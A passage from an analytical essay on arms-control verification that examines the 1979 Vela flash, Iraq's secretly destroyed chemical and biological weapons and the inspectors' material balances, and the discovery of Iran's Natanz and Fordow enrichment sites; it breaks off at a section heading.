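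The Ruina panel and the Navy laboratory also disagreed about how unusual the sound was. The panel called the signal weak and counted 176 signals above the background in 156 hours, more than one an hour. The laboratory said the pulse was about 300 times as strong as the noise and that it had found nothing similar in the 30 days before or after. The two may have been describing different stations or different echoes. The laboratory's 300-page report would probably settle the matter, but it was still classified when De Geer and Wright wrote, so they relied largely on a letter the laboratory's research director had sent to the White House.

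The other evidence came from the thyroid glands of sheep. Nuclear fission produces iodine-131, which has a half-life of about eight days and builds up in the thyroids of grazing animals. Lester Van Middlesworth of the University of Tennessee regularly tested glands from a Melbourne slaughterhouse. He found a faint signal in glands from sheep killed on 22 October 1979, which he measured on 12 November. By then, about 99 percent of any iodine-131 produced on the day of the flash would have decayed.

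Van Middlesworth at first thought there was no iodine in the glands. He changed his mind in February 1980, when he measured them again and found that the signal had gone, as it would if iodine had decayed. He put the original signal at six standard deviations above the background, a Navy reviewer put it at five, and Harold Beck of the Department of Energy put it at one. A year later they agreed on 3.1. Chance alone would produce a signal that strong about once in a thousand measurements, but that figure does not account for other errors, such as contamination from radon, which Beck suspected.

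The wind could have carried fallout from the islands to south-eastern Australia by 26 September, when rain fell on the sheep's pastures. Air monitors in Australia and New Zealand detected nothing, although De Geer and Wright calculate that the cloud would have been too thin for them to detect. *The Vela Incident*, an account by the South African museum Ditsong, notes that New Zealand sheep had no iodine-131. The Australian result adds some support for a test, but would be weak evidence on its own.

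The combined evidence makes a nuclear explosion more likely than not. Measurements of the flash, the sound and the iodine roughly agree on the time and place, though analysts looked for the last two because they already knew about the flash. John Deutch, then a senior energy official, still thinks no test took place. He and a colleague asked the National Security Agency to search intercepted communications, and it found nothing. *The Vela Incident*, a more recent account from Space.com, treats the question as open.

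### South African bomb, Israeli bomb or no bomb

| Explanation | Main support | Main difficulty | What it would mean for South Africa's uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| South African test | It had a bomb programme and owned the nearby islands | It had too little HEU, and its design was meant to have a much larger yield | One core gone, and some records false |
| Israeli test, with or without South African help | Israel had the material and the expertise | No physical evidence shows who did it | Probably nothing |
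| No test | The sensors disagreed, and searches of intercepts found nothing | The first peak and the underwater sound need other explanations | Nothing |

The best evidence against a South African test is the timing of the country's HEU production. The Y Plant had produced HEU for only about nineteen months before the flash, from January 1978 until the accident of August 1979. Kelley writes that South Africa probably did not have enough for a test by September, and that the IAEA team's analysis of the enrichment records supported this. But the historian Anna-Mart van Wyk thinks there was enough for one bomb, though perhaps not for both a test and a bomb.

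Even if van Wyk is right, South Africa had a bomb's worth of HEU two months after the flash. According to Stumpf, the AEC put the plant's first HEU into the demonstration device in November 1979. A test in September would have used up that uranium, and the plant produced no more HEU until July 1981. The audit of HEU transfers later covered that device's core.

This argument depends on the accuracy of the dates in the AEC's records. Suppose South Africa exploded its first core in September 1979, made another after July 1981 and falsified the records. The plant would then have produced about 55 kg more HEU than South Africa declared. The overall uranium balance could not have revealed this, because its uncertainty was more than ten times one core, and neither could the electricity records, which began only in 1980. Inspectors would have had to find the forgery in the operating logs.

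The size of the explosion also makes South Africa a less likely source. Kelley gives the expected yield of its completed devices as 14 to 19 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the flash. A bomb can explode with less force than intended, but a shortfall this large would have been a major failure.

The case for an Israeli test rests mostly on Israel's capability and second-hand accounts. Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had carried out a test. CBS reported the same that month, citing an Israeli book that the country's censors had banned. Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer convicted of spying for the Soviet Union, later said he had heard unofficially that the flash was a joint test. Kelley also mentions court evidence that South Africa had provided a port and other support. Israel has denied responsibility, according to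 the NZ Herald's *Researchers Radioactive Australian sheep bolster nuclear weapon test claim against Israel* (2018).

Leonard Weiss, a former Senate aide, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A double-flash from the past and Israel's nuclear arsenal* (2018) that De Geer and Wright's study of the sheep and sound evidence made a test virtually certain. This goes further than the study, which calls the combined evidence "a strong indicator". If there was a test, Israel most likely conducted it. The case for South African help is weaker, because a ship could have reached the remote islands without that help.

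### What was wrong with South Africa's denial

Stumpf said in 1995 that South Africa was not responsible for the flash and had not been involved in it with anyone else. The production dates support the first claim, but his other arguments are weaker. He pointed out that South African stations had detected no fallout, although they had picked up fallout from northern-hemisphere tests in the 1960s. But the winds at the latitude of the Prince Edward Islands blow mainly from the west and would have carried fallout towards Australia. A storm near the islands could also have washed much of it into the sea.

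He also said it was unreasonable to think that South Africa could have built a "clean" bomb, one that produced little fallout, without testing it first. But fallout from an ordinary bomb could also have gone undetected, because a small explosion far out at sea might have left little for distant stations to find. His remaining argument was that South Africa had signed the treaty banning tests in the atmosphere. That gave it a reason not to test, but it could still have broken the treaty.

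In 1993, officials gave inspectors a worse answer. Kelley recalls senior officials repeating, almost word for word, that South Africa had never used information from any nuclear test in its weapons programme. They added in private that the country had not carried out a test. But the scripted answer would have been true even if South Africa had lent Israel a port and received no data in return. Officials should have said directly whether South Africa had carried out a test, whether it had helped anyone else do so, and whether any of its HEU was missing.

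### Which records could have helped

The most useful record would have been a dated receipt from outside the AEC showing that the demonstration device contained its HEU before July 1981. Because the plant produced no HEU between the flash and July 1981, such a receipt would have shown that the core existed before the flash and was not used in it. The register of the disused coal mine at Witbank, which held the device for a time, might have provided this evidence, as might Armscor's record of receiving the device, if the transfer took place early enough.

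To answer the charge of helping Israel, South Africa could have opened its port records and naval logs for September 1979. It could also have published its fallout readings, along with the smallest amounts its stations could detect. An instrument at a research station on Marion Island, one of the Prince Edward Islands, recorded an unusual change in the upper atmosphere at about the time of the flash. The data were very poor, but independent scientists could have examined the originals.

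None of this would have given South Africa access to the American evidence. The *Editor's Note* (2018) in *Science & Global Security*, which published both reanalyses, argues for releasing all the records and holding a joint international review. An accused state should ask for the same and offer its own records to the reviewers.

The flash gave people a reason to distrust South Africa's account of its past, but it was poor evidence that the country still had a hidden bomb. An Israeli plutonium bomb would not have affected South Africa's uranium accounts, and a South African test would have destroyed a core rather than left one in storage. If a South African test had been proven, inspectors would have had to go through the AEC's records again, because the AEC would have had to falsify the same records they used to check the rest of its HEU. Without that proof, the IAEA could reasonably accept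 the inventory while the flash remained unexplained, as it did when it drew its broader conclusion for 2010.

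## Accounting for weapons destroyed in secret: Iraq, 1991 to 2003

Inspectors had no records of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons comparable to South Africa's uranium accounts. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed nearly all the weapons it had hidden from UN inspectors, so its later claim to have none was largely true. But Iraq had first lied about the weapons and had kept few records of their destruction, and in twelve years it never proved the claim.

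Iraq had to prove that it had disarmed because of Resolution 687, which the UN Security Council adopted on 3 April 1991, after the Gulf War. The resolution required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and all missiles with a range above 150 km, and to let international inspectors supervise the destruction. Economic sanctions would continue until it complied. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and the IAEA handled the nuclear programme. Unlike South Africa, which explained its past voluntarily, Iraq was legally obliged to account for its weapons programmes, and gaps in its account counted against it.

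### Hiding the weapons, then destroying them

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons programmes, argued that Iraq should declare only what the inspectors already knew about. *Sanctions with Inspectors* (Pauly, 2025), a book chapter that draws on captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, shows that the government followed this advice for years. In 1991 Iraq declared some of its missiles and chemical weapons and denied having biological or nuclear weapons programmes. UNSCOM later compared what Iraq had declared with what it had withheld, in an account that the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008) republished.

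| Weapons | Declared in 1991 | Kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Operational missiles | 48 | 85 |
| Conventional missile warheads | 18 | 83 |
| Chemical or biological missile warheads | 30 | 45 |
| Biological weapons | None | All |

The first plan did not last long. In late June 1991, Iraqis fired warning shots over the heads of an IAEA team, but the team still filmed hidden uranium enrichment equipment. The government feared another war. According to the Iraq Survey Group, which the United States set up after the 2003 invasion to investigate Iraq's weapons, a senior official told the scientist Mahmud Firaj Bilal to destroy all the hidden chemical and biological munitions within 48 hours. When Bilal said this was impossible, the official told him to use the air force and the missile force. In the rush, the Iraqis forgot ten tons of an ingredient for mustard agent, which blisters the skin and lungs.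 They remembered it a month later and destroyed it without ever declaring it.

The secret destruction violated Resolution 687 and deprived Iraq of its best evidence. In November 1997 Iraq told the Security Council that "no written and no visual records were kept", because it had not expected to have to prove anything. This was an exaggeration, since Iraq did produce papers on the destruction of 527 bombs, among other things. But the CIA later concluded that Iraq had destroyed most of the records that could have confirmed its account. South Africa had also shredded papers, but it kept the ones that tracked its uranium.

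In September 1991 inspectors seized documents about Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, and Iraqi officials tried to stop them from taking the documents out of the car park. When inspectors presented evidence that year, Iraq admitted doing weapons research at a site called Al-Atheer. In March 1992 it disclosed that it had secretly destroyed missiles and chemical weapons, but it still hid its biological weapons programme.

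Iraq lied even in its disclosures. It said it had destroyed 15 missile warheads at Nibai on 9 July 1991, and supplied a supporting document. UNSCOM checked an aerial photograph from that day and saw no warheads and no destruction. Iraq also said it had destroyed missile launchers in July 1991, and for six years it coached witnesses to repeat the story. In August 1997, after UNSCOM had checked its photographs again, Iraq changed the date to October. As far as anyone knows, the launchers were gone, but Iraq had shown that it would falsify the history even of weapons it no longer had.

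### Four years of "full, final and complete" declarations

By early 1995 UNSCOM had overwhelming evidence of a biological weapons programme. On 1 July Iraq admitted producing biological agents on a large scale but denied putting them into weapons. Five weeks later Kamel defected to Jordan, and the government had to assume that he would tell the inspectors everything.

Officials gathered papers, microfiches and videotapes from the weapons programmes, locked them in a henhouse on Kamel's chicken farm and hinted that inspectors should look there. This let them blame Kamel for the concealment. The CIA later judged the handover a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face, and found that major concealment had ended in 1995. At the time, though, some of the new information, such as the extent of the work on biological bombs and warheads, surprised the inspectors and made them wonder what else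 Iraq was hiding.

Iraq then submitted new declarations in 1996 and 1997, under the title "Full, Final and Complete Declaration", but its numbers kept changing. One example was the R-400, an aircraft bomb that could carry chemical or biological agents. Between 1992 and 1998 Iraq raised the number it said it had made from 1,200 to 1,550, and changed its account of what it had filled them with. Corrections like these could have come from honest work on poor records, but UNSCOM had already seen three or four versions of other accounts and had little reason to assume that they had.

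Inspections stopped in December 1998. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under Hans Blix, but its inspectors did not enter Iraq until 27 November 2002.

### How a bomb becomes unaccounted for

Inspectors calculated what was missing with a material balance, as they had for uranium in South Africa. For chemical bombs:

unaccounted for = acquired − used in war − destroyed − still in stock

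UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) puts the number of aircraft bombs that Iraq made or bought for chemical and biological agents at more than 30,000. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of about 12,000, most of them empty. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed another 2,000 empty bombs and lost 450 full ones in a fire. UNSCOM could not fully verify either claim. Inspectors had eliminated all the stocks they knew of by 1998, so Iraq must have used the remaining bombs, at least 15,500, against Iran in the 1980s, lost them in the Gulf War or kept them.

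Inspectors could not count the chemical bombs Iraq had already used in its war with Iran, so they depended on documents. UNMOVIC had obtained an Iraqi air force document in which the number used was 6,526 lower than Iraq had declared. If the document was right, another 6,526 bombs were unaccounted for.

Iraq replied that an officer had compiled the document in 1995 and had left out three airbases, whose records had been destroyed after the bases were occupied in 1991. This omission would explain the whole discrepancy if the three bases had used an average of about 2,175 bombs each. UNMOVIC was still reviewing the explanation in March 2003 and wanted the officer's name and address.

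The figure of 6,526 was therefore the difference between two documents, and nobody had seen the missing bombs. Iraq might have hidden them, but it might also have dropped them without recording it, destroyed them, or counted them wrongly. A country that had fought two wars and destroyed its own records would have had gaps like this whether or not it had kept any bombs, so the gap was only weak evidence that Iraq had kept some. It did show that Iraq had not met its obligation to account for them, and people who already suspected Iraq could easily mistake that failure for strong evidence of hidden bombs.

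In February 2003 Iraq started digging up the range where it said it had destroyed its biological R-400 bombs. Within weeks it had found eight complete bombs, 94 base plates and more than 250 fragments. UNMOVIC doubted that the excavation would settle whether Iraq had destroyed all the biological bombs, because the base plates of biological and chemical R-400s looked the same and nobody could confirm how many bombs Iraq had made. Without a known starting total, even a count of every fragment in the ground cannot show that no bombs are left.

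### Ten thousand litres of anthrax

The most alarming item on UNMOVIC's list was anthrax. Iraq declared that it had made 8,445 litres, all before the end of 1990. But UNSCOM had found traces of anthrax on equipment at a vaccine plant where Iraq said it had made only botulinum toxin, another biological agent. UNMOVIC suspected that the plant had made anthrax in the first two weeks of January 1991, just before the Gulf War. The plant and the fermenters at Al Hakam, the main biological weapons site, could together have produced about 7,000 litres in that time.

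The next question was whether Iraq had enough growth medium, the nutrients on which bacteria feed. UNMOVIC estimated that 7,000 litres would take 140 kg of one ingredient, yeast extract:

140 kg ÷ 7,000 litres = 20 grams per litre

Iraq said that 167 kg of yeast extract had been lost or stolen. At 20 grams per litre, this would be enough for 8,350 litres of anthrax.

This showed that Iraq could have made the extra anthrax, but not that it had. Iraq had imported about 43 tonnes of growth media, and UNMOVIC could account for the total only to within a few percent. One percent of 43 tonnes is 430 kg, three times the amount of yeast extract missing, although only part of the total was yeast extract. UNSCOM had also supervised the destruction of about 1,400 kg of unidentified media, which could have included the missing yeast extract.

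UNMOVIC also cited "credible information", which it did not describe, that Iraq had held about 7,000 litres more biological agent than it declared. Iraq said it had about 3,400 litres of anthrax left after filling its weapons, so an extra 7,000 would bring the total to about 10,400. Iraq claimed that it destroyed the leftover anthrax at Al Hakam in July and August 1991. UNMOVIC found this hard to believe because it had information that Iraq had moved the anthrax elsewhere before the war. By that summer, staff at Al Hakam were removing signs of the weapons programme before inspectors arrived, so they were unlikely to have brought the anthrax back. UNMOVIC concluded that there was a "strong presumption" that Iraq had not destroyed about 10,000 litres, which might still exist.

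UNMOVIC had good grounds for rejecting Iraq's account of when and where it destroyed its anthrax, but much weaker grounds for thinking that the anthrax had survived. Iraq had indeed lied. After the invasion, Iraqi staff admitted that they had concealed how they moved and destroyed the anthrax in 1991. The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq had probably destroyed it, although the group could not fully document this.

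### The last four months

In November 2002 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1441, which demanded a "currently accurate, full and complete declaration". Iraq delivered more than 12,000 pages on 7 December. UNMOVIC (2003) found little significant new information in them about the banned programmes and little new supporting evidence. If Iraq had done nothing since 1998, it would have had little to add about those years, but it still needed better evidence about the old weapons. Iraq also made careless mistakes, such as leaving out about 650 kg of growth medium imported in 1988, an omission it had to correct in February 2003.

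In January 2003 inspectors found 12 empty chemical rocket warheads in a storehouse. Iraq said it had overlooked them since 1991. A few more turned up at another depot, and one contained a liquid that proved to be contaminated water. UNMOVIC saw the discovery as a sign that Iraq had no accurate inventory, a more modest conclusion than deliberate concealment. Without an accurate inventory, Iraq could not have given a complete list even if it had wanted to.

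Iraq became more cooperative in the final weeks. Experts found that one of its missiles, the Al Samoud 2, exceeded the range limit, and on 1 March Iraq started destroying its stock under supervision. On 7 March Blix told the Security Council that he needed above all either credible accounts of the unaccounted-for items or the weapons themselves, "if they exist". Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported the same day that his inspectors had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

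UNMOVIC's list of unresolved issues, dated 6 March, sorted about 100 questions into 29 groups and suggested what Iraq could do about each. The list was meant to stop anyone from changing the requirements later. Many of the suggestions were to present any remaining weapons or produce documents about them. Iraq could do little with these, because it had no weapons left and had destroyed the documents. Other suggestions were practical. Iraq could have pressed its scientists to give private interviews and named the rest of its chemical weapons experts, since it had listed fewer than 132 and UNMOVIC knew of more than 325 at a single site.

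### Why the nuclear file was easier to close

The IAEA had no unresolved disarmament issues in Iraq as of December 1998, so it had to check only whether Iraq had restarted work during the four years without inspectors. Kelley writes that by 2003 the agency had thoroughly documented the absence of any nuclear programme.

Iraq had never finished a nuclear weapon, so the IAEA did not have to trace thousands of munitions through a war. Plants that make plutonium or highly enriched uranium are also usually large and few in number. After the 1991 war, the IAEA removed tonnes of nuclear material from Iraq, including the highly enriched uranium. Iraq would have had to enrich the remaining uranium further to use it in a bomb, and inspectors knew what an enrichment plant would look like.

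Chemical and biological weapons had no such bottleneck. A fermenter can make vaccine, beer or anthrax, and Iraq had taken only two years to build Al Hakam and fill it with biological agent. Iraq could also have hidden a significant stock in a small space. Some of the old agents had decayed, so UNMOVIC could worry less about leftover botulinum toxin, but mustard agent was still highly pure after more than twelve years in its shells.

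The IAEA was right that Iraq no longer had a nuclear programme, but it had not found everything left over from the old one. After the invasion, investigators found two cases in which enrichment scientists had kept documents and technology, apparently on their own initiative.

### What the occupiers found

The Iraq Survey Group worked from May 2003 to September 2004, according to *The Iraq Survey Group and the Search for WMD*, a CIA article by Duelfer, who was in charge of the group's final report. The report's key findings, which begin with the chapter *Regime Strategic Intent*, were that Saddam had ended the nuclear programme in 1991, and that Iraq had destroyed its hidden chemical weapons the same year and abandoned its biological weapons programme by the end of 1995. Saddam wanted to rebuild some of these capabilities once sanctions ended, but the investigators found no formal plan for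 doing so.

Iraq's declarations were still incomplete. Its intelligence service had run secret laboratories for testing poisons, an official had kept some bacterial seed stocks until 2003, and engineers had designed missiles with ranges far above the permitted limit. From May 2004 the team recovered dozens of old chemical munitions.

The team reached its verdict after fully examining less than 0.25% of more than 10,000 arms caches (about 25), and estimated that it had seen at most a tenth of Iraq's munitions. Its confidence came mainly from captured documents, interviews with officials who no longer answered to Saddam, and the lack of any sign of new production. It relied heavily on Bilal for its account of the 1991 destruction, and acknowledged this as a weakness.

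Investigators never resolved some gaps in the accounting. Iraq had filled about 70,000 artillery shells with chemical agents, mostly mustard, and inspectors could not account for 550 of them, less than 1 percent. Most officials told investigators that the shells had burned in an accidental fire, but a former head of Iraq's weapons industry said that a military unit still had them in early 2003. The investigators could not determine which account was true, even with Iraq under occupation.

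Even accounts that balanced were sometimes false. UN inspectors had accepted Iraq's figures for about 1,000 chemical R-400 bombs. The team later heard from several sources that Iraq had dropped a few of them on Shia rebels in March 1991, which the inspectors had not known.

### Why Iraq did not come clean

Iraq repeatedly told the world that it no longer had the weapons, which is hard to reconcile with the popular explanation that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had them. Pauly found no new evidence of such a bluff in the Iraqi records. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iran was Saddam's main reason for wanting the weapons, but that does not mean he was bluffing about having them. He wanted to look strong, so fear of Iran may have made him less willing to advertise weakness, but it does not explain why Iraq spent years giving false details about launchers and warheads.

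Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, gives a better explanation. Iraq could not get sanctions lifted by denying its past, but each new admission also made relief less likely because it proved that Iraq had lied before. By 2002 an admission could also strengthen the case for war. Braut-Hegghammer adds that the government had much more trouble getting its own officials to cooperate with inspectors than outsiders realised. Some feared that a disclosure would anger Saddam even if he had authorised it.

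The recordings support this. In May 1995 Saddam's advisers discussed how to account for 17 tons of biological material without admitting that Iraq had put biological agents into warheads. Kamel advised keeping quiet about the warheads, but he defected three months later and revealed them. The reaction to the chicken farm papers then showed that Iraq's fear of making admissions had been reasonable.

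Pauly puts more of the blame on the United States, which never convinced Saddam that honesty would be rewarded. In August 1991, while Iraq was hiding its whole biological programme, Saddam complained to advisers that he had given the Americans everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. He had a much better case later. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its disarmament obligations, and in 1998 Congress made it American policy to remove him.

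Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections also threatened Saddam's life. The Special Security Organization both hid weapons programmes and guarded the president, so an inspector who learned how it worked could help somebody overthrow him. Saddam had grounds for this fear, because the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. The threat explains why Iraq obstructed visits to palaces and security offices, but not why it gave false dates for destroying missile launchers in the desert.

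These motives probably mattered at different times. In 1991 Iraq's leaders hoped that inspections would end quickly if nobody found anything, and they kept some options for rebuilding. By the middle of the decade they were trapped by their earlier lies. After 1997 they had good reason to think that even a perfect declaration would not end the sanctions.

### Whether any proof could have prevented the war

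The United States and its allies invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003, thirteen days after Blix and ElBaradei reported to the Security Council. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides scholars of the decision into two schools. One holds that the Bush administration mainly wanted to protect the United States from Iraqi weapons and links to terrorist groups, and the other that it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second school is right, the administration would still have had its main reason for war even if Iraq had proved it had disarmed.

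Debs and Monteiro, who belong with the first school, think the main aim was to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. If that school is right, proof had a better chance of working, but it would still have had to persuade people who had already made up their minds. A critic of their theory on Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, replies that the administration was already convinced Iraq was developing banned weapons, whatever the facts were. The nuclear issue supports the critic. It supposedly mattered most, and inspectors had their best evidence of absence on it, yet ElBaradei's report did not stop the invasion.

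Coe and Vaynman are more hopeful. They argue that Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections if these had not endangered the regime, and that the inspections would have satisfied the United States. They cite the Iraq Survey Group as proof that such inspections were possible at modest cost. But the group worked after the government had fallen and with its leaders in custody, conditions that no inspection could have reproduced while Saddam remained in power. Even then, the group physically checked only a small part of the arsenal.

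Iraq's best opportunity was in July 1991, when it could have asked UNSCOM to watch Bilal's teams destroy the hidden munitions. That would have settled much of the later argument, though not the question of how many bombs Iraq had dropped on Iran. By March 2003 the most useful thing Iraq could still offer was the truth about the anthrax. This might have persuaded some governments to give the inspectors more time, but Iraq would also have had to admit that its December declaration was false, which Resolution 1441 treated as a serious offence. Any evidence Iraq still had would probably not have changed the US decision to invade.

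## Finding sites a state has not declared: Natanz and Fordow

Inspectors spent years looking in Iraq for weapons that turned out not to exist, but in Iran they missed two uranium enrichment sites. An exiled opposition group revealed the site at Natanz in 2002, and the leaders of the United States, France and Britain revealed the one at Fordow in 2009. The IAEA had been inspecting Iran's declared facilities since the mid-1970s, but neither discovery began with an inspection.

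### The opposition group and Natanz

On 14 August 2002 Alireza Jafarzadeh, the US spokesman for the National Council of Resistance of Iran, told a press conference in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. He credited the group's own research and its network inside Iran (Jafarzadeh 2002, *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects*). The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* reports that Israeli intelligence was widely believed to have supplied the evidence, but names no source for this.

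The group identified the right place but was slightly wrong about its purpose. It described Natanz as a nuclear fuel production plant and research laboratory, according to Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002). Jafarzadeh also named a company, Kala, and the name later proved very useful. He claimed that Kala was a front company that ran the project and passed it off as a scheme against desertification, according to Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Update* (2003).

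ISIS used the group's information to find both sites and bought commercial satellite images of them. Arak appeared to be a plant for making heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium and so produce plutonium. Natanz was harder to identify from above because a gas centrifuge enrichment plant can look like any other large underground hall.

In September 2002 ElBaradei, the IAEA's head, asked Iran's vice president whether the reports were true. They agreed on a visit in October, but it did not take place until 21 and 22 February 2003. Iran then declared two enrichment plants at Natanz for the first time, according to *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), the first of three IAEA reports that year with the same title. Iran had already installed more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings at the pilot plant. The main plant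 was to hold over 50,000 centrifuges.

Iran said that it had developed its centrifuges from published information and computer simulations, without putting any uranium in them. According to the IAEA's August 2003 report, the agency's centrifuge experts judged that the machines were an early European design, and that nobody could have reached this stage without testing them on uranium hexafluoride gas. Iran then changed its story, saying that it had decided to start the programme in 1985, not 1997, and had received centrifuge drawings through a foreign middleman in about 1987.

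### What environmental sampling can find

Work with uranium releases particles too small to see, which settle on floors, ducts and machinery and are very hard to remove completely. An inspector collects them by wiping a surface with a clean cloth, then seals the cloth in a bag. A laboratory then picks out individual uranium particles and measures the isotopes in each with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that separates atoms by weight.

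Measuring the particles one at a time is important. Suppose a cloth picks up 999 particles of natural uranium and one of the same size at 90 percent enrichment. The average U-235 content is:

(999 × 0.711 + 1 × 90) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.80 percent

An average enrichment of 0.80 percent is close to that of natural uranium, but the single particle at 90 percent means either that somebody enriched uranium to that level nearby or that the particle came from somewhere else. The measurement cannot show how much material there was.

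At Natanz, inspectors took samples before Iran brought any uranium into the pilot plant, to get a clean baseline. On 11 June 2003 the IAEA told Iran that the samples contained highly enriched uranium (HEU), which Iran had never declared. Later results showed two types of HEU. Iran said the HEU came from contamination on imported centrifuge parts, although it had previously called the programme home-grown.

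The front company's name had meanwhile led inspectors to a workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran. Iran admitted making centrifuge parts there but denied using uranium, and at first refused to allow sampling. It opened part of the workshop in March and all of it in May, and allowed sampling in August. By then it had altered the premises considerably, which it said was to turn a storage building into a laboratory. The samples still contained particles of HEU and low-enriched uranium.

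The cylinders of uranium hexafluoride gas that Iran had imported in 1991 provided another clue. Inspectors noticed that one was lighter than declared, and that 1.9 kg of gas was missing in all, about 0.2 percent of the total. Iran blamed leaking valves, and later added that the store could reach 55°C in summer. In October it admitted testing centrifuges with uranium at Kalaye, and its officials then explained that the tests had used the missing gas.

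The IAEA concluded in a November 2003 report that Iran had worked on centrifuges for 18 years and on laser enrichment for 12, and had separated a small amount of plutonium without reporting it. The agency found that Iran had followed a policy of concealment until the previous month, but found no evidence at that time of a link to weapons.

The most alarming result, the HEU particles, had a fairly innocent explanation. In May 2005 Pakistan sent the IAEA centrifuge components from its own programme, and the particles on them largely matched those found in Iran. The agency judged that the evidence, on balance, supported Iran's account of where most of the HEU had come from. The first suspicion, that Iran was making HEU, was therefore probably wrong, but the sampling still helped show that Iran had lied about its centrifuge tests.

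### When a state must report a new plant

Iran could build a plant for 50,000 centrifuges without telling inspectors because of a rule called Code 3.1. The rule is part of the Subsidiary Arrangements, which set out how a state and the IAEA apply a safeguards agreement in practice. Iran's original version, from 1976, required design information on a new plant no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 1992, after the Iraq case, the IAEA's Board of Governors, the 35 states that oversee its work, decided to ask for the information earlier. Under the modified Code 3.1, a state must report a plant as soon as it decides to build it. Iran did not accept this version until 26 February 2003, a few days after ElBaradei's visit.

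Iran could therefore argue that the secrecy at Natanz had been legal. This was probably right for the main plant but is doubtful for the pilot plant. Iran put uranium into the first centrifuge on 25 June 2003, so the 180-day deadline fell on 27 December 2002. Iran would have met it if ElBaradei had visited in October, as planned, but he visited in February, when Iran was about two months late. However, the rule applied only "normally", and the IAEA's June 2003 list of Iran's failures concerned imported uranium, laboratories and waste rather than Natanz.

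In March 2007 Iran announced that it was going back to the 1976 version, arguing that its parliament had never ratified the change. The IAEA replied that neither side can alter the arrangements alone, and that the safeguards agreement contains no way to suspend them. The agency has the better case, since Iran had accepted the new rule in writing and followed it for four years. But the IAEA's legal adviser told the Board in 2009 that it was hard to treat use of the older rule as a breach of the safeguards agreement itself, so the penalty for going back was unclear.

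### How Fordow came to light

On 21 September 2009 Iran sent the IAEA a letter saying, with few details, that it was building another enrichment plant. Four days later Barack Obama, Nicolas Sarkozy and Gordon Brown announced at a summit in Pittsburgh that Iran had been building the plant in secret for years. It was at Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom.

American officials said they had known about the site for several years, and that Iran had written its letter because it had learned that the site had been discovered. Leon Panetta, then head of the CIA, told Time magazine that Western agencies first noticed unusual activity there in 2006, including the arrival of an anti-aircraft battery. American, British and French intelligence services then watched the site together. They could see Iran tunnelling and guarding it, but Iran has many military tunnels. The governments wanted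 to be sure this one was for enrichment, because an early accusation would have let Iran leave the hall empty and call it a bunker.

The delay hindered the IAEA's inspectors. For about three years, some of the agency's most powerful members suspected a hidden plant while the inspectors were trying to judge whether Iran's declaration was complete.

Inspectors first entered Fordow in late October 2009. They found a plant laid out for about 3,000 centrifuges, with none yet installed. The plant's size was the main argument that Iran had a military purpose. If each centrifuge did roughly one separative work unit (SWU) a year, the plant would do about 3,000 SWU a year. A large power reactor needs about 100,000 SWU a year, so Fordow would have taken over thirty years to enrich enough uranium to run one reactor for one year. But 28 kg of weapons-grade uranium would have taken it only about a year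 and a half, since that needs about 4,400 SWU at the South African plant's rate of 158 SWU per kilogram. Starting with low-enriched uranium from Natanz would have been much quicker.

Iran said that Fordow was a fallback in case Natanz was bombed. The fear was reasonable, and Natanz was later bombed, but Fordow was too small to be much use as a fallback for making reactor fuel.

The two sides also disagreed about when the project began. Iran said that it had chosen the site for enrichment in the second half of 2007, a date that helped its case because it came just after Iran had gone back to the old reporting rule. On Iran's reading of the law, the deadline was 180 days before the plant first received uranium, which happened in late 2011, so the letter of 2009 was more than a year and a half early. The letter was about two years late on the IAEA's reading. The agency had satellite images of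 construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. If Iran had already decided by 2006 to build an enrichment plant there, it broke the rule that it admitted was then in force. Iran replied that the earlier digging had been for general civil defence, and the images could not show whether that was true.

### What the Additional Protocol adds

A gap in the ordinary rules meant that Iran did not have to declare Kalaye Electric, because a workshop that makes centrifuge parts is not a nuclear facility. Iran told the IAEA that visits and sampling there would be obligatory only under an Additional Protocol.

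A state that applies the protocol must also declare its uranium mines, its centrifuge workshops, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and its plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples at locations they choose. If Iran had been applying the protocol, failing to declare Kalaye would have been a violation, and inspectors would have had a right to take samples there before anyone altered the building.

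Iran applied the protocol voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006, and again from January 2016 to February 2021 under its nuclear deal with six world powers. Construction at Fordow resumed in 2006. The timing may be a coincidence, but the tunnelling took place after inspectors had lost their best means of asking about it.

The protocol would not necessarily have revealed Fordow. A state can also omit a plant from its declarations under the protocol, and inspectors still need a reason to request access to a particular site. The protocol also depends on the state granting the access it promised. Iran was applying the protocol in 2020 when it refused the IAEA access to two suspected sites for months. It agreed to allow access on 26 August, and inspectors then visited the first site and took samples, as Crisis Group recorded.

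### Checking a tip

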